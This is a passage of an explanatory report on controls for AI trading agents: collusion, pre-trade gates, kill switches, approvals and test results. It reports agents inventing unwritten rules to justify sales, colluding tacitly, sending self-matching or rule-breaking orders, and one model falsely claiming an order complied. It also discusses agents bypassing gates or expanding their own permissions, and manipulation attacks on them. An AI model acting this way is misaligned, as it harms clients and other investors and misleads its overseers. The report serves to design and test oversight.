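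There are good replies to the worry about herding. The Bank acknowledged that the practical effects were uncertain and that AI might improve risk management, so that fewer firms were forced to sell when prices fell. It also cited the Financial Stability Board's point that fund managers could use AI to tailor portfolios more closely to clients, which would make holdings less alike. Herding is also an old problem among human investors. In a later letter, which MPs published in April 2026, the Bank said it was using simulations to study AI risks, including herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

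A mandate can reduce how much a desk adds to crowding, but it can't prevent crowding. A stop that halts trading adds less to a fall in prices than one that sells everything. A firm can use public filings to find out which of its shares are popular with other funds. These filings arrive weeks late and leave out a lot, so only a regulator can hope to see the whole market.

### Tacit collusion

Learning traders might also stop competing with each other. A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price can profit by buying it, but a large purchase pushes the price up and reveals the information. If several traders know the same thing, each competes to buy before the price rises, though as a group they would earn more if they all bought less. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses a simple model of two such traders. When they form a cartel, they trade about a quarter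 less than when they compete and earn one-eighth more. The extra profit comes from other investors, who get worse prices.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether algorithms could reach such an outcome on their own. They simulated a market with a dealer who sets prices, investors who trade at random, others who respond to the price but not to news, and a few informed traders. Simple trained policies called Q-learners played the informed traders. A Q-learner keeps a table with the estimated value of each possible trade in each situation, and after a trade it updates one entry:

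new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience and ρ is the weight on future profits. At first, the algorithm often trades at random to explore. Later, it nearly always chooses the trade with the highest estimate.

Dou and colleagues found that trading algorithms learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing, even though they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. This happened in two ways, depending on the market.

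In a market with little random trading and many investors who ignore news, the algorithms learned to trade gently as long as the last price had moved only moderately. After a large move, which suggested that someone had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while. This worked much like a threat, because it made it costly for any one algorithm to start trading aggressively.

In noisier markets, or those with few investors who ignore news, the cause was a flaw in how the algorithms learned. An aggressive trade occasionally loses a lot by chance. The algorithm then sharply lowers its estimate of that trade's value and stops trying it, so the estimate is never corrected. Errors caused by good luck don't last as long, because the algorithm repeats a trade that looks profitable and the new results soon correct the estimate. Over time, the algorithms abandon aggressive trades that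 would have been profitable, and all of them profit from the lack of competition. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), the financial commentator Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", arguing that it means a secret agreement, whereas the Wharton study rules out any agreement, communication or intent. His definition fits ordinary usage and largely matches the legal one, since competition authorities look for communication or a shared purpose. But in the study's simulations, markets became less liquid and prices less accurate whichever way the traders had stopped competing. A conduct clause that bans "coordination" would probably not cover this behaviour, although it would still harm other investors.

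Tran and Yu object that high profits alone do not prove collusion, because a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats. To look for punishment, Tran and Yu copied a running simulation, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compared how the other trader behaved in the two versions. Q-learners in their trading market had moved 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, but they did not respond when a rival traded more aggressively, and the rival gained by doing so. Tran and Yu trace this to the learning flaw that Dou and colleagues had identified. The two studies are compatible because Dou and colleagues expected punishment only where investors who ignore news are common, and Tran and Yu's basic market has none.

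Language models also earned cartel-like profits without forming a cartel. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by having it trade against copies of itself. In one market, it earned 15% more than competing traders would, slightly more than a cartel would be expected to earn. But it had only learned to order the exact number given in its prompt, and it did the same when it traded alone. Untrained language models rarely punished a rival, and GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as a competing trader would.

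Research on algorithms that set prices for goods suggests that tacit collusion may be fragile. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports that coordination between Q-learners fell by 80% when each was paired with a partner from a different training run. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents settled into high prices after about 195 rounds on average, but a language model and a Q-learner did not. The algorithm's design also matters, as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes some learning agents that converge to competitive prices. None of these experiments involved trading, but if their results carry over, a market where firms use different systems would be better protected against collusion as well as crowding.

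All of this evidence comes from simulations with a handful of traders, and Dou and colleagues found that collusion weakens as the number of informed traders rises. Their study was still a working paper in July 2025, with a revise-and-resubmit request from the American Economic Review. A position limit would not catch this behaviour, because a trader who holds back takes smaller positions and so stays within the limit more easily. A firm that trains its own policies could instead require a test like Tran and Yu's before launch and restrict training against copies of the same policy.

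## How are the limits enforced when the AI system sends an order?

In the example mandate, a pre-trade gate enforces most of the numerical limits and a kill switch enforces the daily loss limit. Other controls apply to an AI agent's orders both before and after they reach the market. In 2026, two firms described the controls they favour in comments to the Financial Stability Board on the draft practices for AI. JPMorganChase wrote on 22 July about the controls it is building for more advanced agents in future. DX Research Group (DXRG), which has run AI trading agents in a cryptocurrency market, described what it had learned from them.

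DXRG's experiment, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days, starting in February 2026. Customers put real money into 3,505 accounts, and a language-model agent traded each one in a closed market of 12 cryptocurrency tokens. All the figures come from DXRG.

### Identity, credentials and capital

The first control limits who can send an order. If five agents and two people share a login, the firm cannot tell from its records who bought the shares, or cut off one agent without cutting off everyone. DXRG recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person or institution and to a particular version of the agent's policy. JPMorganChase suggests that, for some uses, firms should also be able to see who configured, approved and supervised the agent.

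The agent's credentials determine what it can do. Both firms favour least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access it needs. The agent on the example desk needs to read prices and holdings and submit orders to the gate, but not to transfer money or open accounts. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's key in DX Terminal Pro could exchange tokens but could not withdraw funds or change the customer's settings. Someone who took control of such an agent could not send the money directly to themselves, but they might still profit by making it trade with them at prices that favour them.

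The simplest limit on losses is the amount of money in the account. An agent with $5,000 that cannot borrow, sell short or sell options cannot lose more than $5,000. This limit is less helpful on a $100 million desk, but the firm could start the agent with $5 million in a separate account and add money as results come in. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends spending caps for each tool and dry runs before an action takes effect.

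### Why the gate sits outside the model

A limit in a prompt is only text, and the rest of a language model's input can affect whether the model follows it. Before the launch of DX Terminal Pro, DXRG found that agents treated permission to allocate "up to 33%" as a target. When it moved a sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, without changing the wording, the share of the agents' written reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. In one group of tests, agents justified 57% of their sales with rules that nobody had written. Changes to the prompt reduced this to 3%, but a hard limit needs to work every time.

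A separate program that checks orders by comparing two numbers gives the same answer to the same order, whatever the model has read. It works equally well for a conventional algorithm with a bug or a trained policy that cannot read instructions. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes an agent for prediction markets, points out that fixed checks outside the prompt also give reasons for each rejection that an auditor can follow. The agent's checks reject orders based on out-of-date information too.

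Current models still send orders that checks have to stop. In the simulated market of *ReguSim* (2026), checks rejected 8.9% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra and 18.9% of those from Kimi K3. These rates overstate how often the models ignored a rule, because some checks used details that the models had not seen.

The gate protects the account only if orders have no other way to reach the market. The gate should therefore hold the broker's credentials, and the agent should be able to send orders only to the gate. An agent with a web browser logged in to the broker's site could bypass the gate.

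The agent must also be unable to change the limits. The SEC applied the same principle in 2010 when it refused to let customers run the financial controls on their own orders, because such a customer "would be policing itself". DXRG argues that an agent should never be able to expand its own permissions through the text it generates. The gate therefore needs its own login and its own copy of the limits, which neither the agent nor the agent's engineers can edit.

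The data used to calculate the limits needs the same protection. If the agent could change the recorded value of the account from $100 million to $120 million, a 10% cap would rise from $10 million to $12 million without any change to the percentage. The gate should take holdings and cash from the broker or custodian, and prices from a source the agent cannot write to.

The two firms disagree about how much regulators should prescribe. DXRG proposes at least eight controls for any agent that can make transactions, including fixed limits outside the model and a tested kill switch. JPMorganChase asks the board not to require the same controls for every agent and warns that many of these practices are still new. The bank's argument is persuasive for an agent that only drafts research, but DXRG has the better case for one that sends orders, since conventional trading algorithms already face similar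 requirements.

Even a good gate limits the damage from bad decisions but doesn't detect them. Someone who manipulated the example desk's agent could still make it trade up to $20 million a day. Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026) replayed three months of cryptocurrency futures prices with and without a gate in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*. The gate reduced the largest fall in the account's value from 46% to 3%, but it failed to block 73% of the simulated attacks. Three of the five authors work for the AI trading company True Trading, and smaller positions would reduce losses in almost any falling market. Still, the result shows why a firm should not treat small losses as proof that nobody has manipulated its agent.

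### Counting open orders

A gate can use the right limit but compare it with the wrong total. Suppose the example desk holds $9.0 million of one company's shares, and its cap is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. The agent sends three orders to buy $0.8 million more each, and each arrives before any earlier one has been filled. The table shows what two gates would do.

| Order | Gate that counts only filled positions | Gate that also counts open orders |
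|---|---|---|
| First $0.8 million | $9.8 million: accepts | $9.8 million: accepts |
| Second $0.8 million | $9.8 million: accepts | $10.6 million: rejects |
| Third $0.8 million | $9.8 million: accepts | $10.6 million: rejects |

The first gate checks each order against the same $9.0 million holding, so it accepts all three. If all three are filled, the desk will own $11.4 million of the shares, or 11.4% of the account. The second gate also counts the $0.8 million already waiting in the market, so it rejects the second order.

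A limit on the size of each order does not limit the total quantity an agent can order. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests controls on trading agents in a simulated market. One control limits the size of each order, so it could reject an order for 60 lots but accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. Another control caps the total quantity waiting to trade on each side of the market.

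The gate must keep its total accurate as orders change. If $0.3 million of the first order is filled, the holding rises to $9.3 million and the open amount falls to $0.5 million, so the total is still $9.8 million. If the agent cancels the order, the gate should keep counting it until the broker confirms, because it might still be filled. The gate should also ignore open sell orders when calculating the remaining room, because they might not be filled. If two orders arrive at the same moment, the gate must check them one after the other, or both could use the same remaining room.

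An order can also become too large after the gate has accepted it. If the client withdraws $4 million of cash while the first order is open, the account falls to $96 million and the cap to $9.6 million. The holding and the open order still total $9.8 million, which is now over the cap. Nandi and colleagues' simulated gate checks the total only when a new order arrives. A live gate should check again whenever the account changes, and in this case cancel the order.

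Some strategies send many orders that will probably be cancelled, and counting each one in full can block legitimate trading. The SEC therefore allows brokers to discount open orders when they measure a customer's credit exposure, as long as they keep checking the model behind the discount. If only a quarter of the desk's orders usually filled, the gate would count the three orders as $0.6 million, bringing the total to $9.6 million, and accept them all. But orders to buy below the market price tend to be filled together when the price falls, so the holding could still reach $11.4 million. A discount is therefore unsuitable for a client's hard limit, though it may make sense for a broker's credit threshold.

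Using several brokers creates a similar problem, because none of them can see the whole position. In an SEC example, a broker that splits a customer's $1 million limit equally among five exchanges can allow only $200,000 at each, even if the customer has no orders at the other four. If the example desk split its remaining $1 million of room equally between its two brokers, each would reject an $800,000 order that the mandate allows. A single gate that checks every order before the desk chooses a broker is better.

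### Rejection or correction

When an order breaks a limit, the gate can reject it or change it to fit, which is called clipping. Say the agent proposes holding 14%, 12% and 8% of the account in three companies, with the other 66% in cash. Under a 10% cap on each company, clipping reduces the first two holdings to 10%, leaves the third at 8% and raises cash to 72%. OpenPM's critic makes this kind of correction.

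Clipping is a simple form of projection, which replaces a forbidden request with the nearest permitted one. Borjigin and colleagues define it as

a_new = the action a in F that makes D(a, a_requested) as small as possible

Here F is the set of permitted actions, and D measures how far an action is from the request. For a single cap, the result is the smaller of the request and the cap.

When several limits apply, the nearest permitted portfolio may include a purchase that the agent never proposed. Suppose the mandate also required at least 30% of the account to be in shares. The clipped portfolio has only 28%, so the gate would have to raise the third holding from 8% to 10%. Clipping alone also loses information, because the agent proposed a larger holding in the first company than in the second, but the clipped portfolio holds equal amounts of both. The gate could keep the proportions by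 shrinking all three holdings to 10%, 8.6% and 5.7%, but cash would then rise to 75.7%.

A gate should clip an order (reduce it to the limit) only when the order is slightly over. It should reject an order that is far over, because clipping an obvious mistake can still let a large mistaken trade through. Clipping Citigroup's $444 billion basket to $4 billion, for example, would still have left an enormous mistaken sale.

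Correction also distorts strategies whose positions depend on each other. As in the earlier example of the two oil companies, cutting one side of a hedged pair leaves the fund with a bet it did not intend to make. Rejection can have the same effect if the gate checks each order separately, since it may accept the purchase and then reject the short sale meant to offset it. The gate should check the pair together and accept both orders or neither. Even then, one side may be filled before the other, so the mandate needs a limit on the unhedged amount.

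The problem is worse if the gate makes the change silently. An agent that requested 14% and later finds only 10% in the account may treat the order as partly filled and keep trying to buy the rest. Another agent may sell shares it does not own, or plan its next trade around a hedge that does not exist. The gate should therefore return the corrected order and the reason, and stop an agent that keeps sending the same rejected request. A trained policy may not be able to use a written reason, so its developers should apply the same corrections during training. Otherwise, it will learn from profits on positions it can never hold.

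### Proving each order compliant

Some developers want stronger assurance than ordinary software checks provide. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, April 2026) proposes that an agent's order should go ahead only if a computer can prove that the order satisfies the firm's rules. The proposal uses Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step is valid.

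The firm would first write its rules in English. Harmonic's AI model Aristotle would translate them into Lean, and the firm would store the translation. When the agent proposed a trade, another program would intercept it, collect information such as the available capital, and turn the trade into a statement to prove. The trade would proceed if Lean's kernel accepted the proof. Otherwise, the system would block it and record why.

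For the desk's second order, the statement would be

9.0 + 0.8 + 0.8 ≤ 10.0

This is false, so no valid proof exists and the system would block the order. For the first order, 9.0 + 0.8 ≤ 10.0 is true. The proof guarantees that the order satisfies the rule only if the numbers in the statement are right. If the system had missed the first order, it would also have proved that the second was compliant.

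The rule itself may also be wrong. Rashie's example of an English rule is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." This could limit each trade or the day's trades in total. If Aristotle used the first meaning, an agent could make three trades worth 9% each and receive a valid proof for every one, although together they would use 27% of the capital. Lean would detect an invalid proof, but it can't check whether the rule means what the compliance officer intended.

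Rashie acknowledges that translation is the main weakness and that an attacker might manipulate it. He suggests a fixed table linking financial terms to Lean symbols, and a trial period in which the firm compares the system's decisions with those of its compliance staff. But he claims the system would make a firm "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". That does not follow, because a rule about position size, for example, cannot detect insider trading.

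Rashie reports no trials of the system. His figure of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon Web Services' tests of Cedar, a language for deciding who may use which computer resources. The figure excludes the time a trading firm would need to collect current prices, holdings and open orders.

For a limit as simple as the 10% cap, ordinary code can make the same comparison. Formal proof would be more useful if the firm applied it to the gate itself. Let H be the value of the shares the desk holds, O the value of its open orders to buy more, and C the cap. The gate accepts a new order of value q only if

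H + O + q ≤ C

If H + O starts within the cap, it stays there when the gate accepts an order. A completed purchase moves value from O to H without changing the total, and a cancellation or sale reduces it. The holding therefore cannot exceed the cap, whatever orders the agent sends. The proof assumes that prices and the account's value stay the same, and that no purchase costs more than the gate allowed for. The firm could meet the last condition by requiring every order to state a maximum price. Rising prices could still cause a passive breach.

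Amazon already uses Lean in a similar way. It has proved that a Cedar rule forbidding an action always overrides one that permits it. A trading firm could similarly prove that its gate never lets any combination of the desk's permissions override a client's ban.

### Orders that need a person's approval

If the gate blocks a trade that the firm still wants to make, who can approve it depends on whose limit it would break. If the firm's risk committee has set a cap of 10% but the client allows 12%, the committee can let a duty manager approve a holding of 11%. If the client's own cap is 10%, the firm needs the client's permission.

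JPMorganChase recommends deciding in advance which actions are forbidden, which need one person's approval and which need two people's. The decision should depend on the action's possible consequences and whether the firm could reverse it. For example, a purchase of $1 million of a large company's shares is usually easy to reverse, while a sale of thinly traded bonds may not be.

DXRG says that for the approval to be meaningful, the person must see the exact order and the current state of the account, and the approval must expire. Any change to the order requires a new approval. For example, a duty manager might approve a purchase of 10,000 shares at no more than $80 each before three o'clock. The agent could not use that approval to buy 12,000 shares or pay $81. The gate should also check the order again just before sending it, in case another trade has used up what was left of the limit.

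Requiring human approval makes trading slower and more expensive. JPMorganChase suggests reviewing how often people approve, change or override an agent's requests to catch managers who approve everything. If the desk repeatedly needs exceptions to the same limit, the risk committee should decide whether to change it.

### Brokers, exchanges and live monitoring

Once an order leaves the firm, the broker and the exchange run their own checks, some of which catch errors that the desk's limits miss. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for two shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a cap on order value would not catch the mistake, but a check that compares the order's price with the current market price would.

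Exchanges can also slow or pause trading when prices move sharply. FIA (2024), a futures industry trade association, recommends these controls and tests of how firms' software works with an exchange. None of these checks enforces the client's own limits.

Another check prevents an account from trading with itself. If one agent offers to sell a share at $80 and another agent for the same account offers to buy it at $80, the trade would be recorded but leave the account's holdings unchanged, and a regulator might suspect an attempt to fake trading activity. The gates in TradeGauntlet reject a new order that would match one of the account's own. A firm with several agents needs to check orders across all of them.

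The firm should monitor active orders in real time. The SEC suggests early warnings as a customer approaches a limit, so the gate could alert the desk when the holding and open orders together reach $9.5 million. The SEC does not require firms to carry out surveillance for manipulation immediately.

Monitoring can also reveal patterns across accounts. On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, agents in 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. They could not communicate, but they used the same model and could all see the rising price and trading volume. Each purchase could comply with its account's limits, so DXRG recommends that firms also monitor their agents' combined orders. This happened in a small market of highly speculative tokens, so it does not show how often it would happen with large companies' shares.

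### The kill switch

A kill switch should work even if the agent does not respond, so it needs its own credentials and its own connection to each broker. If it used the agent's login, the firm might lose the ability to cancel the agent's orders when it cut off the agent.

Once someone presses the switch, the gate should first refuse new orders from the agent. The switch should then cancel the open orders, wait for each broker to confirm, and record any trades completed in the meantime. The gate must keep accepting cancellations throughout. TradeGauntlet's gates likewise can block new orders from an account that cancels too many orders, but they always allow it to cancel more.

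Stopping everything is usually safe for the example desk, which only buys shares and does not borrow, but it may be dangerous for a fund with hedges. Suppose an agent is buying $6 million of one bank's shares and short-selling $6 million of another's, so that a general fall in bank shares would have little effect. If the switch stops the agent after it has bought the full $6 million but shorted only $2 million, the fund is left with a $4 million bet on bank shares rising. A 5% fall in both would cost the fund $200,000, whereas the full hedge would have offset the loss.

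Some hedges need constant adjustment. A fund that has sold options may buy or sell shares throughout the day to offset changes in the options' value. If the agent stops, the hedge becomes less accurate with every large price move. A switch that cancels every order could also remove orders the fund had placed to limit its losses.

The agent in *Beyond Forecasting* has a less drastic stop. Once the account has fallen a set percentage from its peak, the system refuses new positions but still lets the agent close existing ones. This suits a trader that does not hedge. In the example of the two banks, however, it might block the rest of the short sale because selling more would increase a position.

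A rule that allows only trades that "reduce risk" needs a precise measure of risk. Suppose the fund has bought $6 million of shares and sold $2 million short, so its gross position is $8 million and its net position is $4 million. If it buys back the shares it sold short, its gross position falls to $6 million but its net position rises to $6 million. If it completes the hedge by selling another $4 million short, its gross position rises to $12 million but its net position falls to zero. The gate could compare the two trades using a stress-loss limit. Completing the hedge would rank as less risky if the main danger were a fall in all bank shares, but might not if the committee were more worried that the two banks' prices would move apart.

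JPMorganChase recommends considering what an agent should do when a system it depends on fails, or when continuing could make an error worse. The agent might pause, return to a known safe state, or hand over to a person or another process. A hedged fund must define its safe state in advance as a particular portfolio, because doing nothing may increase its risk.

The firm should still stop a faulty agent from trading. If it does not know what the agent has bought, as happened at Knight, it should first stop all new orders and then find out. If the positions are clear, a person or a simple separate program can complete the hedge using trades the risk committee approved in advance. The firm should practise this regularly, including when the usual manager is away.

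### Reconciliation and restart

The gate's record of the account can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the gate sends the desk's first $0.8 million order to the broker, but the connection fails before the broker replies. The order may or may not have reached the market. If the agent treats the order as failed and sends another, the desk could end up with $10.6 million of the shares. The gate should treat the order as open until the broker gives a definite answer.

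The firm can check its own records against a drop copy, a separate report of its trades from the exchange or broker. PostTrade 360's *FIA's best practices for automated trading risk controls* reports that FIA recommends this comparison, and controls both before and after trades. If the records differ for a share, the gate should refuse further purchases of it.

Firms also need to be clear about what their records count. DXRG reports that 99.9% of the valid transactions its agents submitted were settled successfully. This figure excludes proposals that its checks had rejected, so it measures how reliably the system completed permitted trades. It does not measure how often the agents tried to break a limit or whether the trades were good. In its letter, DXRG recommends reporting proposals, rejections, submissions and completed trades separately.

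DXRG recommends that a firm recover from a stop in stages, by comparing its records with the market's, testing the system again and explicitly authorising it to restart. The firm should also check the agent's memory, because it may still list orders that the kill switch cancelled. On the example desk, the duty risk manager could clear that list, load the holdings from the custodian, and lower the cap on each order from $2 million to $200,000 for the first day.

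## Do AI traders keep to their limits in tests?

A gate can stop a forbidden order, but a firm also needs to know how often its AI trader tries to send one. Several studies published in 2026 measured this for language-model agents and trained portfolio policies. Two used simulated markets, one replayed past prices, and one asked models to judge fixed portfolios without trading; none took place in a live market. Their results vary with the limit, the model and the instructions.

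### Orders that break the rules

Nandi and colleagues tested two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in their simulated market, TradeGauntlet. Each of the 1,680 sessions lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the latest prices, its open orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders.

In half of the sessions, the model had to buy 40 lots, each a fixed quantity, as cheaply as possible. Sonnet bought nearly all of them and Haiku about 60%. Neither model set off a conduct alert on this task.

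In the other half, the model was a market maker, told to keep its position within 30 lots. Every conduct alert in this half came from the model sending an order that matched one of its own earlier orders, so that the account traded with itself. Without a gate, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. When the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct, it did so in 2 of 30. Haiku did so in only 3 of 240 ungated sessions, but it traded much less than Sonnet and so had fewer opportunities.

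The reminder did not noticeably reduce Sonnet's trading. It reduced Haiku's completed trades by 2.8 lots per session, from about 13, with no detectable fall in alerts. A sentence that improves one model's conduct may only reduce another's trading, so a firm should test a prompt change on the model it uses.

Self-matching is a narrow kind of misconduct, and the study provides little evidence about position limits. Even the sessions without a gate enforced a maximum position, so they do not show whether the models would have stayed within a limit that was not enforced. Both models come from one developer, Anthropic, and the study used only one wording of the reminder. About 7% of the sessions were incomplete because the software could not read one of the model's replies.

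*ReguSim* covers more rules. A model starts with $100,000 and makes three decisions a day for ten simulated days under one of five sets of rules. Some sets ban short sales, forbid selling shares bought the same day, or block trades when the price has moved too far since the previous close. The strictest set also limits any position to 1% of the account. The simulated price jumps about 15% on the fourth day and drops about 15% on the seventh so that the models run into the price limits.

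The table adds a third model, Claude Fable, to the two rejection rates given earlier. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Average share of orders rejected | Sessions with no orders | Average share rejected in sessions with orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | About 15% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | About 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | About 23% |

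A session without orders counts as one without rejections, so a model that often places no orders gets a lower rejection rate. Astra has the lowest rate overall, but in the sessions where it traded, its rate was slightly higher than Fable's. Similarly, the model in OpenPM that held only cash kept to its limits by taking no positions.

Kimi's rate for breaches of market rules alone was 11.8%, almost the same as Fable's 11.5%. Kimi's other rejected orders needed more cash, shares or short-selling capacity than the account had. Those look more like poor arithmetic than disregard for a rule, although a gate has to stop both kinds of order.

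In a smaller comparison, *ReguSim* gave the models the account details and thresholds missing from the original prompts. The checks still rejected 7.8% of Astra's orders and 12.3% of Fable's. Missing information therefore probably does not explain most of the rejections, though there were too few sessions for a firm conclusion.

Instructions about risk made a larger difference. The checks rejected 3.2% of Astra's orders when the prompt described the trader as conservative and 14.6% when it described the trader as aggressive. For Kimi, the rates were 9.0% and 28.8%. All three models also had more orders rejected when the prompt made maximum profit their only goal than when it asked for good returns within the rules. The compared sessions had different simulated prices, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the wording exactly. They are still a good reason to test an agent with the purpose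 clause from its real mandate.

A model may also state a rule correctly and then break it. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and claimed that the order complied. A firm could have learned from the explanation that the model knew the rule, but it would have had to check the order itself to confirm the breach.

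*ReguSim* also has weaknesses. Every accepted order is filled completely at the current price, which real markets do not guarantee. Kimi completed only 77% of its planned sessions. The researchers reached the models through another company's service, without proof of which model answered.

### What a gate hides

When Nandi and colleagues switched on the gate, Sonnet's self-matches fell to zero because the gate rejects every order that would cause one. The drop therefore isn't evidence that Sonnet had become more careful. The rejection log shows that Sonnet still sent 16 such orders over 60 gated market-making sessions.

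The same problem arises whenever a gate is stricter than the surveillance rule behind it. Suppose the best price in the market normally has 10 lots on offer. A gate that allows an account at most twice that amount on each side of the market will stop it at 20 lots. If surveillance raises an alert only at three times the normal amount, or 30 lots, no sequence of orders can trigger an alert. Nandi and colleagues prove that whenever the gate's multiple is lower than the alert's, there will be no alerts whatever the agent does.

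Tests should therefore count the orders an agent attempted when judging the agent, and the orders that got through when judging the gate. To test the alert fairly, a firm needs orders that the gate would have blocked, which it can run in a simulator. Some simulated manipulation in the study raised no alerts, so surveillance can miss misconduct even when there is no gate.

The gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading, meaning the smaller of the amounts it bought and sold, by 3.2 lots per session (uncertainty range 1.9 to 4.3), or about 15%. Of the 89 orders the gate rejected, 63 broke a rule that allowed the account to have orders at no more than two prices on each side. Only 16 were self-matches, and nine exceeded the cap on the total quantity waiting to trade. A firm worried only about self-matching could probably avoid much of this reduction by leaving out the rule on price levels, though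 it would lose that rule's protection against other misconduct.

Nandi and colleagues also ran conventional trading algorithms through the gates. With the total capped at twice the normal quantity, a small market maker and two programs that worked through large orders were almost unaffected. A patient market maker lost 31% of its volume, but its profit did not change detectably. When the researchers halved the cap, one of the large-order programs completed 20 percentage points less of its order, and the larger market makers could hardly trade. Lost volume can therefore overstate the harm from a limit, and a modest change in the limit can make a strategy unworkable.

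### Training a policy to keep to its mandate

Developers have to build limits into a portfolio policy's training because the trained policy cannot process a written reminder. Yıldız and colleagues tested how well this works without a gate. Their policy divided an account each day among ten exchange-traded funds: five that hold shares, three that hold bonds, and two that hold gold or silver. They trained it on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested it on prices from January 2021 to May 2026.

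A separate statistical model used measures such as volatility to label each day as a bull market, a bear market or a crisis. The mandate had six rules, counting each minimum and maximum separately, and their thresholds changed with the label.

| Measure | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration score | At most 0.35 | At most 0.28 | At most 0.40 |
| Shares | 40–80% | 15–50% | At most 30% |
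| Bonds | 10–40% | 25–60% | At least 30% |
| Commodities | No minimum | At least 5% | At least 15% |

The concentration score is the sum of the squares of each holding's fraction of the account. Ten equal holdings score 10 × 0.1², or 0.10, and an account with everything in one fund scores 1.

Ordinary training adjusts the policy to earn higher returns. Yıldız and colleagues added a second term for compliance:

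total = return term + λ × (−ln P)

Training minimizes this total. The return term falls as the policy earns more, P is the estimated probability that the policy's portfolio complies, and λ is the weight on compliance.

To calculate P, the training program draws eight random variations on the policy's preferred portfolio and scores each one on all six rules. A portfolio scores 1 on a rule if it meets the limit with at least two percentage points to spare, about 0.68 if it is exactly at the limit, and 0.10 if it is five points over. The program multiplies each portfolio's six scores together and averages the eight products to get P.

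At the main setting of λ = 0.15, the extra term is about 0.02 if P is 0.9 and about 0.35 if P is 0.1, so the policy can lower the total by moving towards permitted portfolios. The training program can use the gradual scores to work out which way to move, whereas a plain pass or fail would only indicate that the portfolio was wrong.

A more common method, the reward penalty, subtracts an amount from the policy's return whenever it breaks a rule. The policy can learn to break the rule when the extra profit is likely to exceed the penalty. The new term keeps compliance out of the return calculation, but training still adds the two terms together. The result can therefore be a compromise between them, and not every portfolio is guaranteed to comply.

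The table gives the test results. The figures for trained policies are averages over five training runs.

| Strategy | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies trained without limits | 96–98% | 98–100% | 92–116% |
| Policy with a reward penalty | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Policy with the compliance term | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% |
| Equal amounts in all ten funds | 7.2% | 100% | 69.5% |
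| Simple rule-following program | 0% | 0% | 58.1% |

The compliance term clearly worked better than the penalty. But its breach rate of 4.8% looks less impressive next to the equal split, which needed no training and was in breach on 7.2% of days. An account with half its money in shares, 30% in bonds and 20% in commodities meets all the bull and bear rules, and breaks the mandate only in a crisis. A breach rate depends heavily on how demanding the mandate is, so it is hard to interpret without a simple comparison like this.

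Yıldız and colleagues found a related effect when they changed the thresholds so that one portfolio could satisfy the rules for all three kinds of market. Breaches fell to zero in the most permissive version, but the policy almost stopped adjusting to market conditions. A client who wanted the desk to sell shares in a crisis would have seen no breaches recorded, even though the desk barely reacted.

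Part of the lower return came from the mandate, which limited how much of the account could be in shares during a period when an S&P 500 fund roughly doubled. But the rule-following program earned 58.1% under the same rules. It started from an equal split and moved to the nearest permitted portfolio, without predicting returns. The rest of the shortfall therefore came from the policy's own choices. Yıldız and colleagues found that the policy learned little about which funds to prefer within each asset class. They also set trading costs at zero, which overstates all the returns, especially those of the unconstrained policies, which traded far more.

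An outside check is still necessary, because a policy that breaks its mandate on 4.8% of trading days would be in breach on 12 days in a 250-day year. A typical breach was 4.6 percentage points, or $4.6 million on a $100 million account. Breaches were most frequent on crisis days, when they could do the most damage. On those days, the policy broke the mandate about a quarter of the time, always by holding too much in shares. Breaches were roughly twice as common in the first few days after the crisis rules took effect as later in the crisis.

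As Yıldız and colleagues increased the training pressure, λ, the breach rate dropped quickly at first and then levelled off at around 5%. Results on crisis days differed widely between training runs, so a firm that trains one policy cannot assume it will match the average. The 4.8% breach rate applies only if the policy always uses its preferred portfolio, since adding random variation increases breaches.

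The rule-following program consulted the limits each day and never broke them, which shows how easily an outside check can do better. Yıldız and colleagues call such a check "non-negotiable" in production. They see the training as a way to make the check intervene less often, so that the account's final portfolio stays close to the one the policy chose.

### Judging whether a portfolio complies

Some firms may want a language model to check a portfolio rather than trade it. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) includes 40 tasks that test this. In each task, the model receives a fixed portfolio and a mandate, and must decide whether the portfolio meets each limit and whether it complies overall.

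In one example, a portfolio may hold at most 5% in any one company and 25% in any one sector, and its beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the market, must be between 0.8 and 1.2. The correct answer is that the holding in the insurer AIG breaks the company limit, the financial companies together break the sector limit, and the beta is within range.

The score for each task is

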